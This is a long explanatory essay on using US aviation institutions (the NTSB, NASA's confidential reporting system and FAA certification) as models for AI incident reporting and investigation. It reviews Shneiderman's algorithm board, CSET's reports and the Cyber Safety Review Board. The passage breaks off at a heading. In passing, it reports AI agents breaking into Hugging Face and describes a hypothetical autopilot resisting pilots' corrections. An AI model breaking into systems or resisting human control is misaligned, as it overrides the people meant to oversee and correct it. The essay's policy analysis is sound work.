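# Aviation safety as a model for governing AI risk: accident boards, incident reporting and certification

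## How aviation investigates accidents, gathers reports and certifies aircraft

Since at least 2016, researchers, think tanks and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have urged governments to treat dangerous AI failures the way the United States treats air crashes. They borrow from three American institutions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports from aviation workers about errors and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, approves aircraft designs before passengers may fly in them, and penalises people and companies that break the rules.

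The proposals therefore require very different things from lawmakers. An AI board modeled on the NTSB would need access to evidence and independence from the regulator, but no authority over any company's products. A reporting system modeled on ASRS would need a host that engineers trust enough to report their mistakes to. A regulator modeled on the FAA would be a licensing authority that could keep a product off the market.

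### The National Transportation Safety Board

Federal crash investigation began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which gave the task to the Commerce Department. In 1967 Congress merged the government's transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and placed the NTSB inside it as an independent agency for air, road, rail, sea and pipeline accidents. In 1974 Congress took the board out of the department. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of every other federal agency. The department regulates transport and operates parts of it, so a crash can expose its own mistakes.

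Five members lead the board, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms (NTSB, 2024). Staff investigate and draft the report, and the members vote on the cause and the recommendations. The agency has about 400 employees. In 2022 it asked Congress to authorise $129.3 million for the following financial year, rising to $175 million by 2027, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022).

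Under the U.S. Code, the board can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and require testimony and evidence by subpoena. Testimony from these hearings goes into the public record. The Code also sets a prison sentence of up to ten years for anyone who knowingly and without authority removes, conceals or withholds part of a crashed civil aircraft.

Airliners carry two crash-resistant recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound, and specialist teams examine both at NTSB headquarters. A court may give a litigant an unpublished cockpit recording only if a fair trial requires it, and must then restrict who hears it and keep it under seal. Without such limits, pilots would have good reason to object to being recorded while they work.

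An NTSB investigation starts when the board decides to send investigators to the scene. After traveling there, they collect maintenance records, flight logs and interviews from elsewhere. Specialists piece together the sequence of events, staff write a draft, and the board's members adopt a final report, although office directors can approve reports on lesser accidents. If the event looks like a crime, the FBI or local police take the lead, because the board does not investigate crimes. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual target. According to the House committee's figures, the 16 aviation reports that the members approved from 2016 to 2020 took 19 months on average, which is within that range.

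Sixteen reports in five years is few compared with the agency's caseload. The agency gives that caseload, on different pages, as about 1,200 or about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, most of them involving small private aircraft. With either number, 400 people cannot include an expert on every engine, airframe and cockpit system.

The board fills the gap through the party system, in which it invites organisations with relevant expertise to join an investigation as "parties" and lend it their technical staff. For an airliner crash, these usually include the airline, the makers of the airframe and engines, and the unions of the pilots and cabin crew. The FAA is a party by law, and the board chooses the others. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, all party members report to the board, and nobody in a legal or litigation role may take part. The parties help to gather facts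 and check the accuracy of the factual reports, which go into a public file called the docket. They may then submit their own proposed findings, which also go into the docket, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report, and may not speak to the board members during the meeting that decides the outcome.

Lawyers for the victims' families may not join the investigation team. According to the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*, courts have upheld this exclusion despite the complaint that taking an engine apart can destroy evidence the families need. The families' lawyers may attend the public hearings and can later obtain the factual material.

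The investigation leads to a finding of probable cause, the board's formal statement of why the accident happened. The finding is meant to prevent a repeat, and Congress has kept it separate from liability by barring the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. The federal regulation that applies this bar, in the eCFR, defines a board report as the document containing the board's determinations, including probable cause. The investigators' factual findings remain available, so a family suing an airline can use them and argue for a different cause. A manufacturer can help the investigators without the risk that a jury will read the board's conclusions about its product.

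The board cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to adopt its recommendations, as Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* points out, so its staff follow up with the recipients and campaign in public. By August 2024 it had issued more than 15,500 recommendations, and recipients had carried out 82 per cent of the roughly 12,700 that it had closed. That rate is high for non-binding advice, but it leaves out some 2,800 recommendations still open and counts a small change to a manual the same as a new device in every cockpit.

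### One investigation: the 2025 collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines jet arriving from Wichita, Kansas, collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest plane crash on US soil since 2001.

The investigation took a year and put more than 19,000 pages of evidence into the public docket. It had to examine how the FAA's air traffic controllers kept helicopters and airliners apart, but the FAA was also, by law, a party to the investigation and supplied expertise. Congress had separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department for this kind of case.

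Part of the analysis concerned ADS-B, a system for sharing aircraft positions. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and shows the crew the traffic around them. Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most controlled US airspace to carry ADS-B Out, but it has not required ADS-B In. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reported for the Associated Press that the helicopter flew without ADS-B Out that night because of security concerns, although it was only on a training flight.

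Investigators simulated what the jet's crew would have heard with an alerting system based on ADS-B. A spoken warning of traffic ahead and below, three miles away, would have come 59 seconds before the collision, and another, at two miles, 35 seconds before. Nobody can know how the pilots would have responded, but the NTSB (2026) judged the evidence strong enough to recommend that the FAA require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, on every aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out. It also asked the Pentagon for a matching rule for military aircraft in the national airspace. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in all, based on 74 findings.

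In February 2026, four board members wrote to the leaders of two House committees that they could not support the ALERT Act, the House's bill in response to the crash. They said it fell short of the board's recommendations, above all on ADS-B In. The board also published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its recommendations. Tim LeBaron, who heads its aviation office, said that weakening the recommendations would "dishonor the lives" of those who died. The board has no power to regulate, but it was using the authority of its evidence, and the attention that a mass-casualty crash brings, to push Congress.

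The House and Senate passed rival bills and began working on a compromise in the spring. On 17 November 2026, more than 21 months after the collision, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement to require the equipment on airliners and other civilian aircraft. Lawmakers had not yet settled the provisions for the military, although one of the two aircraft that collided was military. Cruz expected the bill to pass before the end of the year.

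The NTSB had urged the FAA since 2008 to adopt its core recommendation, requiring ADS-B In, but the FAA had not done so, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). The FAA had changed some procedures without waiting for Congress. It took steps to keep helicopters and airliners out of the same airspace around the airport, and it stopped controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. A good investigation can thus change how a regulator works within months, yet fail to get a costlier measure adopted if the regulator does not want it and no law requires it.

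### TWA 800 and the weakness of the party system

The obvious flaw in the party system is that the companies that know a machine best also have the most to lose from the findings. Critics can point to the investigation of Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank, though it could not be certain of the ignition source. How hot the tank could become was therefore central to the inquiry.

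Boeing was a party to the investigation and assigned engineers to work full-time with the investigators. The board asked it to search its records for anything on heating in the tank, and its civil aircraft division answered that it had no test data. Boeing's military division had studied the problem in 1980 for the US Air Force, which flew a version of the 747 whose centre tank was overheating. A Boeing librarian found the report on that study during a clear-out in December 1997, and Boeing sent it to the Air Force, treating it as the Air Force's property. NTSB investigators first heard of the report at a meeting in March 1999, asked for a copy and received a summary. They got the full text in June 1999, after a Senate subcommittee intervened.

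This chronology comes from *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter from GAO, Congress's investigative office, then called the General Accounting Office. According to NTSB officials, Boeing had also said early in the inquiry that the temperature in the tank could not rise above a certain level, but backed away from this after both Boeing and the board ran tests. The officials told GAO that the 1980 study would have saved valuable time, and that it might have helped as early as 1990, when the centre tank of a Boeing 737 exploded at Manila airport. They said the safety recommendations might then have come sooner.

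Boeing's civil division admitted that it should have found the study in 1996 and blamed human error in an incomplete search. Boeing (1999) announced that congressional investigators had found no intentional withholding, and quoted Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked for the inquiry, as saying that they had seen no evidence of a conspiracy. In its letter, GAO recorded that Boeing officials knew of no one who had withheld the study on purpose, but drew no conclusion of its own. Whether anyone hid the study hardly matters for the design of an investigative body. The NTSB could have compelled Boeing to produce the study if it had known the study existed, but it depended on Boeing to look for it.

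The board's chairman, Jim Hall, had by then asked the research organisation RAND to review the party system. In a speech, *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, he attributed the strain on the system to a run of unusually complex crashes since 1994 and to an aggressive press. Salon (1999) reported RAND's early finding that NTSB staff worked an average of 52 hours a week, against 42 in the industry. The full review, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the party system works well under most circumstances, despite "inherent conflicts of interest" that could damage, or appear to damage, an investigation's integrity. Lebow and colleagues considered the board's own shortages of training, equipment and facilities an equally serious threat. These shortages make the conflicts of interest worse, because an agency that cannot run its own tests must rely more on the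 manufacturer.

After the review, the Congressional Research Service (2006) still listed the board's heavy reliance on interested parties as an issue that Congress might take up, along with worries that companies lobbied officials over the wording of findings. It noted that some experts had proposed using government laboratories and universities instead. That would have helped with only part of the TWA 800 problem, because an outside laboratory could have measured the heat in a fuel tank but would have known no more than the NTSB about what was in Boeing's archive.

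### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

A more basic limit of crash investigation is that it begins after people have died. ASRS exists because of a crash that followed a similar incident, which another airline's pilots had survived. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud when it descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly and the fact that the controller gave the clearance 44 miles from the airport, on a route without clearly defined minimum altitudes.

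Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United's new internal programme for anonymous reports, and the airline warned its own pilots. The FAA also heard about the incident, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). But there was no established channel for warning other airlines' pilots, and TWA's crew never received the warning.

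The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 but soon saw that pilots would hesitate to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It therefore turned to NASA, which had researchers in human error and no power to punish anyone. Under an agreement of August 1975, the FAA pays for the system and grants immunity, while NASA receives and analyses the reports. Operations began on 15 April 1976.

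Each report form carries a strip with the sender's name and contact details. A NASA analyst first checks for crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the NTSB and the FAA, both with the name attached. For all other reports, the analyst may call the sender to fill in gaps. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and removes anything in the text that could identify the people involved. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

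Two separate protections apply, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. One covers the report: the FAA will not ask NASA who sent it and will not use it, or anything derived from it, in enforcement, crimes and accidents excepted. The other covers the sender when the FAA learns of a violation from some other source. The agency may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension on four conditions:

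- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacks the competence to hold the licence;
- the FAA has found no violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when they knew or should have known of it.

A legal promise that good-faith reporting will not lead to punishment is called a safe harbour. This one is fairly narrow because it protects pilots who promptly report an honest mistake, but not those who broke a rule on purpose or crashed.

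People quickly came to trust the reporting system. In the first three months NASA received 1,464 reports, and about 99 per cent of the senders gave their names, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). NASA issued 130 alerts and received 108 replies. In 70 of those replies, the FAA or another recipient described action to resolve the problem, though in 19 of the 70 the work had begun before the alert arrived. The immunity also did little to weaken enforcement. The FAA asked 169 times whether a report existed that would entitle someone to a waiver, and such a report existed in 16 of those cases.

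By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, 8,846 reports came in, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. The FAA stated in 2021 that no breach of confidentiality had occurred under NASA's management.

NASA concedes that no one can know how many crashes the system has prevented. The reports are also a poor basis for statistics. NASA's *ASRS*, the agency's published case for confidential reporting, warns that they are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, because people choose what to send in. A rise in reports about one type of aircraft may mean more faults or only more conscientious crews. The reports are useful because the person who made the error explains why it seemed reasonable at the time.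 The paper also warns against relying only on company programmes, because a company may suppress reports that embarrass it and because lessons stay inside the company, as one did at United in 1974.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

Unlike the NTSB and ASRS, the FAA can stop an aircraft from flying, and it requires several kinds of approval. For type certification, which approves a design, the manufacturer must show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the FAA's standards. Some of these standards set numerical limits on how likely a dangerous failure can be. For production approval, the manufacturer must show that its factory can build aircraft that match the approved design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, and an airline needs an operating certificate, which depends on its maintenance, training and procedures. Pilots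 and mechanics also hold certificates.

The FAA oversees aircraft for as long as they remain in service, under the heading of continuing airworthiness. Manufacturers must report certain failures and defects. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict them. In the most serious cases it grounds a whole fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes.

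The TWA 800 crash shows how the certifier and the investigator interact. The NTSB sent the FAA recommendations on fuel-tank heating in December 1996, five months after the crash. The FAA then issued several airworthiness directives and, in October 1999, proposed wider rules. The board's final report listed as a contributing factor the "design and certification concept" that keeping out every source of ignition was enough to prevent a tank from exploding, a concept that was not limited to the one aircraft. The FAA had certified the 747 on that concept, so an FAA investigation would have had to find fault with the FAA's own approval.

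## The first proposals for an AI accident board, 2016 to 2024

On 29 November 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that the United States set up a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. His field was interface design, where his work included the hyperlink and better touch-screen keyboards, and one of his principles was that users should stay in control of the machine. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* suggested in 2017 that this principle had drawn him to the subject. The board would have covered any high-stakes algorithm, from an autopilot to a program that sets stock prices, whether programmers wrote it by hand or a computer derived it from data through machine learning.

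### Shneiderman's three kinds of oversight

Shneiderman (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability*, a lecture at London's Alan Turing Institute, divided oversight into three kinds and matched each with institutions that already practised it:

- Planning oversight comes before anyone uses the system, as when a zoning board or an environmental impact statement holds up a building project.
- Continuous monitoring goes on while the system runs, as when the Federal Reserve supervises banks.
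- Retrospective analysis follows a failure, as when the NTSB investigates a crash.

Shneiderman's proposal took only retrospective analysis from the NTSB, and this does not combine well with planning oversight. In Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (2017), a radio interview, he conceded that people usually regard advance review as regulation. He praised Congress for making the NTSB independent, because it often has to investigate the work of government agencies. A board that reviewed a hospital's algorithm in advance and then investigated its failure would have to judge its own review. Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department to avoid that kind of conflict. Shneiderman told a caller that investigation alone "seems one reasonable route", and the proposal is stronger when limited to investigation.

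Shneiderman was tentative about the board's powers. He thought it should have enough "teeth" to investigate, possibly including subpoenas, and should publish its reports so that others could criticise them. He left open whether anyone would have to follow its recommendations. He also wanted developers to face more liability, because most software contracts absolved them of responsibility for failures. Aviation has both independent investigations and liability, but only because Congress barred the NTSB's conclusions from damages suits, a protection Shneiderman did not mention.

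The larger gap is how the board would hear of failures. An airliner crash is public knowledge, but someone refused a loan by a faulty program may never learn that a program was involved. In his lecture, Shneiderman asked for "open failure reporting" but did not describe a channel for it. Three years later the University of Maryland Human-Computer Interaction Lab (2020), which he had founded, listed reporting failures and near misses among the habits of a well-run organisation. Such reporting is closer to United Airlines' internal programme of 1974 than to ASRS, which serves the whole industry.

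He borrowed the flight recorder more often than any other idea from aviation. At a Seattle workshop in 2019, according to GeekWire, he asked for "a flight data recorder for every algorithm". He had already acknowledged in the radio interview that no standard existed for how an algorithm should log its use, and that nobody had tools to search a billion lines of such a log for what went wrong. Another difficulty is that an airliner's recorder stores quantities investigators already understand, such as altitude and airspeed. With a log of a machine-learning program's inputs and outputs, investigators can establish what the program did but may still not know why.

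By the time of the workshop, Shneiderman was following the aviation model less closely. He suggested that the board might instead be a "SWAT team" of algorithm experts who joined other agencies' investigations in health care, road safety, finance and consumer protection. This version has the advantage that investigating a failed medical program also requires knowledge of medicine, and a health agency already employs people who have it. Shneiderman (2023), in *Op/ed*, asked whether the regulators of drugs, securities or communications could take on the job, or whether accounting firms and insurers might do part of it. After six years, the board had become one option among several. He had put the idea to scientists, radio listeners and software developers, and complained in Seattle that it had little support among policymakers in Washington, D.C.

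### Competition, and AI failures as accidents

An accident board that can only make recommendations depends on companies being willing to follow them, and companies in a race may not be. Will Hunt took up this problem in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley published in August 2020. He asked why competition had not made aviation less safe. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes the work as a case study in how an industry adopts AI safety standards. Hunt was thus more interested in aviation as an industry with rivals and customers than in the agency that investigates crashes.

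Other researchers borrowed aviation's engineering methods. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) adapted design checklists for companies' internal auditors, along with failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic search of a proposed design for foreseeable failures. A company could adopt these tools without waiting for an act of Congress, but its competitors would learn nothing from its auditors' findings.

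*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, was the first of these texts written specifically for policymakers. Arnold and Toner acknowledged widespread worry about deliberate misuse, such as drone swarm attacks or authoritarian governments' use of algorithms to discriminate, and asked governments to give accidents the same attention. They sorted failures into three types. In a robustness failure, a system malfunctions when given unfamiliar input. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. In an assurance failure, people cannot properly monitor or control the system while it runs.

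Arnold and Toner illustrated each type with invented disasters, most of them based on real incidents. In one, robotaxis programmed to brake for human faces mistake a singer's portrait on a bus advertisement for a pedestrian and cause thousands of collisions across the country. In another, an airliner's autopilot responds to a faulty sensor and resists the pilots' corrections until the plane hits a hotel. These scenarios were politically useful because accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, so Arnold and Toner could suggest cooperation with industry and even with China, which they believed faced the same risks. The work also reached military readers, because Toner discussed it with the magazine *National Defense*, according to CSET's *Algorithmic Warfare*.

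The one real aviation disaster that Arnold and Toner discuss, the Boeing 737 MAX, counts against any comforting answer to Hunt's question. The aircraft contained no machine learning, but they used it to show that competitive pressure can undermine safety. Boeing rushed the aircraft's development and testing to match a rival from Airbus, and hundreds of people died in two crashes. Aviation already had a certifier, an accident board and a confidential reporting system. Those institutions may well explain why such cases are rare in aviation, but they did not remove the competitive pressure.

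Arnold and Toner wanted the government to consider creating a repository of AI accident reports. They cited two models, the NTSB's records of aviation incidents and the centres through which companies and government exchange intelligence on cyber threats. To get companies to contribute, they suggested, officials could protect commercial secrets, agree on common reporting standards or make some disclosure compulsory.

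They did not propose an investigator. They wanted their repository to help with near misses as well as accidents, but it lacked ASRS's main attraction, protection for the person who made the mistake. The confidentiality they had in mind would have protected a company's secrets instead. An engineer who had nearly caused an accident would have gained nothing by reporting it, and a company could have stayed silent unless the law required it to report.

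They assumed that machine-learning models of 2020 could easily stay in use for decades, as the programming language COBOL has since 1960. That assumption has held up poorly, because developers now replace frontier models within months.

### CSET's case for three reporting channels

In March 2024 CSET returned to the subject with a much more detailed plan. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, addressed American policymakers, who at that point had no law requiring AI companies to report incidents to an outside body. They defined an AI incident as an event in which someone suffers harm, tangible or intangible, that can be linked directly to the behaviour of an AI system. Reports would arrive through three channels:

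- Mandatory reporting obliges organisations to report certain incidents promptly, usually to a government agency, and the law may penalise those that do not.
- Voluntary reporting invites individuals and organisations to report incidents that the legal duty does not cover, under clear guidelines and with lighter obligations.
- Citizen reporting is open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups, including people whom the system has harmed.

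One federal authority would set minimum requirements for all three, and other agencies could adapt them to their own fields. It would need a standard classification of harms so that reports from a hospital and a bank could go into the same statistics. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents to find the root cause and recommend safety rules. Developers would have to build systems that support these investigations, perhaps with a counterpart to the flight recorder that saves a "snapshot" of the model's technical data during an incident.

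The argument for these proposals starts from the premise that AI incidents are multiplying and nobody records them properly. Dixon and Frase found only two organisations that tried to collect them across all fields. The AI Incident Database held 547 incidents by September 2023, and a repository called AIAAIC held more than 1,100 incidents and controversies by July of that year. Both depended on members of the public sending in press reports. The figures are good evidence that the record was patchy, but they cannot show how fast incidents were increasing, because more press coverage of AI would have made the counts grow faster even if the technology had failed no more often.

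Dixon and Frase then argue that any single channel misses too much, citing figures mostly from medicine. New York State's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in its hospitals between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The federal road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, and by May 2023 it had recorded 522.

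Both comparisons have flaws. The Joint Commission collected only events that ended in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, so the two hospital systems may have counted different things. The road figures compare crashes that officials chose to investigate with crashes that companies had to report, and the number of these cars on the road grew over those years. Still, a sixtyfold gap between the hospital systems is hard to explain by definitions alone. Mandatory reporting very probably brings in reports that organisations would otherwise keep to themselves.

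Aviation's ASRS is voluntary, yet it has received more than two million reports. This fits poorly with Dixon and Frase's suggestion that voluntary systems collect little because organisations have no incentive to report without an obligation. They describe ASRS in two sentences, with no figures and no mention of the immunity it offers. The immunity gives pilots an incentive to report, and ASRS takes reports from the individual who made the error instead of the employer who might be embarrassed by it. The better lesson from aviation may be that a voluntary channel works if the reporter gets something in return. Voluntary reports still cannot measure how often something goes wrong, as NASA warns, and a legal duty to report would help with that.

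Another premise is that data from separate collectors cannot be combined. The evidence for this also comes from health care. A non-profit group called the National Quality Forum publishes a standard list of serious medical events, and more than half the states have based reporting laws on it, but many altered the list or used it only as a starting point. The two AI databases had already made the same mistake by classifying harms in incompatible ways. This evidence is convincing, but it does not settle whether one classification could cover everything called an "incident". In May and June 2023, volunteers sent the AI Incident Database thirteen new cases, including a charity's chatbot that gave harmful advice about eating, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, and crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

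The case for an investigating agency relies on aviation and other forms of transport, where, according to Dixon and Frase, investigators find root causes and their findings lead to life-saving rules. Dixon and Frase describe how the NTSB works, its use of recorders and its public list of most-wanted improvements, citing alcohol and drug testing and a ban on using personal electronic devices while driving. But they give no outcome data for aviation, such as accident rates before and after a recommendation or the number of recommendations adopted, which the NTSB does track. The long delay over ADS-B In also contradicts the "direct link" they see between data collection and policy.

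Their closest thing to an outcome figure comes from New York's hospitals. After an analysis of reports led to new procedures in 2001, operations on the wrong patient or body part fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. A drop of eight in one year could be chance. Even if the new procedures caused it, they came from studying accumulated reports, which a regulator's statisticians can do without an independent board.

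Dixon and Frase extend the argument to AI by writing that an investigative board "would be equally useful" for significant AI incidents, but they offer no trial or worked example in support. The claim holds only if an AI failure leaves evidence behind, investigators can find its cause in that evidence, and the cause matters to someone other than the company involved. The proposed recorder addresses only the first condition, and Dixon and Frase expected companies to object to the recorder over trade secrets and security.

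They also changed the investigator's purpose without discussing this. Their agency would, among other things, "keep AI actors accountable". An agency meant to hold companies to account could expect less help from their engineers than the NTSB gets, because the NTSB keeps its findings separate from liability. It would also need that help more, because a new agency would have few experts of its own on any particular model.

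ASRS exists largely to collect reports of near misses, but the plan does not clearly cover them. Its definition of an incident requires harm, so it excludes events that could have injured someone but did not. The voluntary channel could accept reports of these events, but the classification would not require them.

The main alternative in Washington was to use existing regulators. The National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside advisers to the government, had recommended a pilot in which companies would report the most severe events to those regulators. Dixon and Frase objected that a general-purpose system can cross the boundaries between agencies, so some incidents would fall under none of them. They also objected that a threshold of death, substantial injury or a threat to national security would exclude discrimination, which was common. Their objection to scattered reporting is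 sound, but it is a weaker argument for a separate investigator, since reports could go to one central desk and investigations to whichever agency knew the field, roughly as Shneiderman had suggested in 2019.

CSET developed the reporting half of the plan first. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out what a compulsory report should contain. Some governments have since passed laws requiring reports. The idea of a federal investigator came up again in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

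### A wrongful arrest as a test

None of these texts works through how its proposal would handle a real failure, although an ordinary example was available. Arnold and Toner noted that police had arrested people after face-recognition software wrongly matched them to a suspect, and cited a June 2020 news report about the arrest of a Black man in Michigan. In a typical case, officers submit a security-camera image, the software compares it with a database of photographs and returns the wrong man as a likely match, and the officers arrest him.

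The board would first have had to hear of the arrest. The arrest would probably not have met the advisory committee's threshold, because nobody had died or suffered a substantial injury. The EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would have treated many police systems as high-risk and required their developers to report violations of fundamental rights within 15 days. But a developer may never learn that a match was false. The police department eventually learns this, but has good reason to expect a lawsuit. The man or his lawyer would be the most likely to report the arrest, through the citizen channel.

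Investigators using the NTSB's methods would then have reconstructed the sequence of events. They would have wanted the original picture, the version of the software, the photographs it searched and the score it gave the match. They could have rerun the search, and then run many others, to measure how often the software made such errors and whether it made more of them with darker-skinned faces. They would have checked whether the screen showed one name or a list of candidates with a warning. They would also have asked the officers what other evidence they had looked for, and read the department's rules on when a match justifies an arrest.

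Arnold and Toner thought it extremely difficult to explain why a modern AI system produced a particular result, and in this case investigators might never have discovered why the software found two men's faces alike. The board could still have made useful recommendations to the developer and the police, based on the software's error rate and an account of the officers' decisions.

Those recommendations would have applied to some systems much more than others. A weakness measured in one version of the software matters to every department using that version, just as a fault in an aircraft design matters to every airline flying that type. Arnold and Toner had warned in general terms that one flaw can do damage on a much larger scale when many users share a model. But the measurement would not apply to a competitor's software trained on other photographs, nor necessarily to the same company's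 next version. For those, the report could only have listed what to test.

The findings about the officers would have applied more widely. If they arrested a man because they treated a likely match as an identification, any department could make the same mistake with any company's product. A rule that police must find independent evidence before an arrest would apply to every department, and would remain useful through several generations of software. Washington State passed a law in 2020 requiring "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that government agencies base on face recognition. An investigator could have found out whether such review catches false matches, or whether officers tend to agree with the software.

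Identifying a lesson does not ensure that it is adopted. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes aviation institutions as turning one operator's failure into mandatory changes for everyone else. The NTSB supplies the findings, but the FAA makes the changes mandatory. No federal agency had comparable authority over the face-recognition software that local police used, so a department could have read the board's report and gone on making arrests as before.

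## The Cyber Safety Review Board, an earlier attempt to copy the NTSB for software

From February 2022 to January 2025, the United States had a board for digital systems modeled on the NTSB. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) brought together government officials and industry security experts to review major cyber incidents and publish the lessons. It never reviewed an AI failure, but an AI board would work under similar conditions. The evidence for the CSRB's reviews was on private companies' servers, and those companies knew their own systems far better than any official did.

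### The case for a network safety board

PayPal staff had suggested a similar body in 2011, and in February 2018 Representative Denny Heck raised the idea at a House hearing on data breaches. That May, Paul Rosenzweig set out what it would involve in *The NTSB as a Model for Cybersecurity*, written for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. He called the agency the Computer Network Safety Board, the name Heck had used.

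Rosenzweig's example was Equifax, the credit bureau that hackers breached in 2017, stealing the personal data of about 147 million Americans. An independent board would explain why Equifax's defences had failed and recommend improvements, and other agencies would decide whether to require them. Rosenzweig did not want the board to weigh the costs of its recommendations, because he thought the causes of a breach would be hard enough to find without an economic test. Some critics of the NTSB complain that its recommendations can cost more than they are worth.

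Most of Rosenzweig's short paper is about how hacks differ from train crashes. Hacks are far more numerous, and he cited Verizon's annual count of more than 53,000 security incidents and 2,200 breaches. Congress would therefore have to set a threshold for investigation, perhaps by the number of victims or the money lost, and he admitted that any threshold would be arbitrary. Digital evidence also tends to be less conclusive than wreckage, so the board would sometimes close a case without finding the true cause. Finally, hackers would read the board's public recommendations and look for a new way in, so he wanted the board to promise to reduce risk but not to deliver perfect security.

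Liability was another difficulty. Investigators would probably need even more help from a hacked company than from an airline, and the company would fear that the information it gave them would end up in a lawsuit. He thought the rule that keeps the NTSB's final reports out of court had weakened over time, so a cyber board would need a stronger one. He especially stressed studying people as well as machines, because many breaches result from carelessness rather than technical flaws. He didn't think any of these problems ruled out a cyber board.

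### The board that Biden created

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the CSRB on 12 May 2021, five months after the discovery that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software and used it to enter federal agencies. Because he acted by executive order, the board didn't need a vote in Congress, but it also lacked almost everything that only Congress can grant.

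The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) named the board's first 15 members in February 2022. Eight were federal officials and seven came from outside government, including employees of Google, Microsoft, Verizon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Robert Silvers, a DHS under-secretary, was chair, and Heather Adkins of Google was deputy chair. All the members kept their regular jobs. Industry experts on the board helped write its conclusions, whereas the NTSB's party system lets companies contribute facts but keeps them out of the analysis.

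The board had no subpoena power and relied on "voluntary cooperation", Hanson (2026) reported in Newsweek in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. The NTSB can compel a manufacturer to hand over documents and can question its staff under oath. The CSRB was also created by executive order, which could not change the rules of evidence, so companies that helped it had nothing like the statute that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits. Rosenzweig had asked for stronger protection than aviation's.

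The board also had a problem in relying on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for staff and money. CISA is the part of DHS that helps defend civilian federal networks, so if hackers got into one of them, CISA's own work might be among the causes. The NTSB was in a similar position inside the Transportation Department until Congress made it independent in 1974.

Only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign the board a case, according to Hanson. Its charter limited it to "significant cyber incidents", a term from a 2016 presidential directive that covers events on computer networks likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public confidence, whether or not a hacker is involved. That definition answered Rosenzweig's call for a threshold, but the board still could not examine a qualifying incident unless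 one of the three officials assigned it.

Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack. DHS instead gave it a newer problem, a flaw in software called Log4j, and the board never reviewed SolarWinds. If the NTSB needed the transport secretary's permission to investigate, it could miss a major crash in the same way.

### Log4j and Lapsus$
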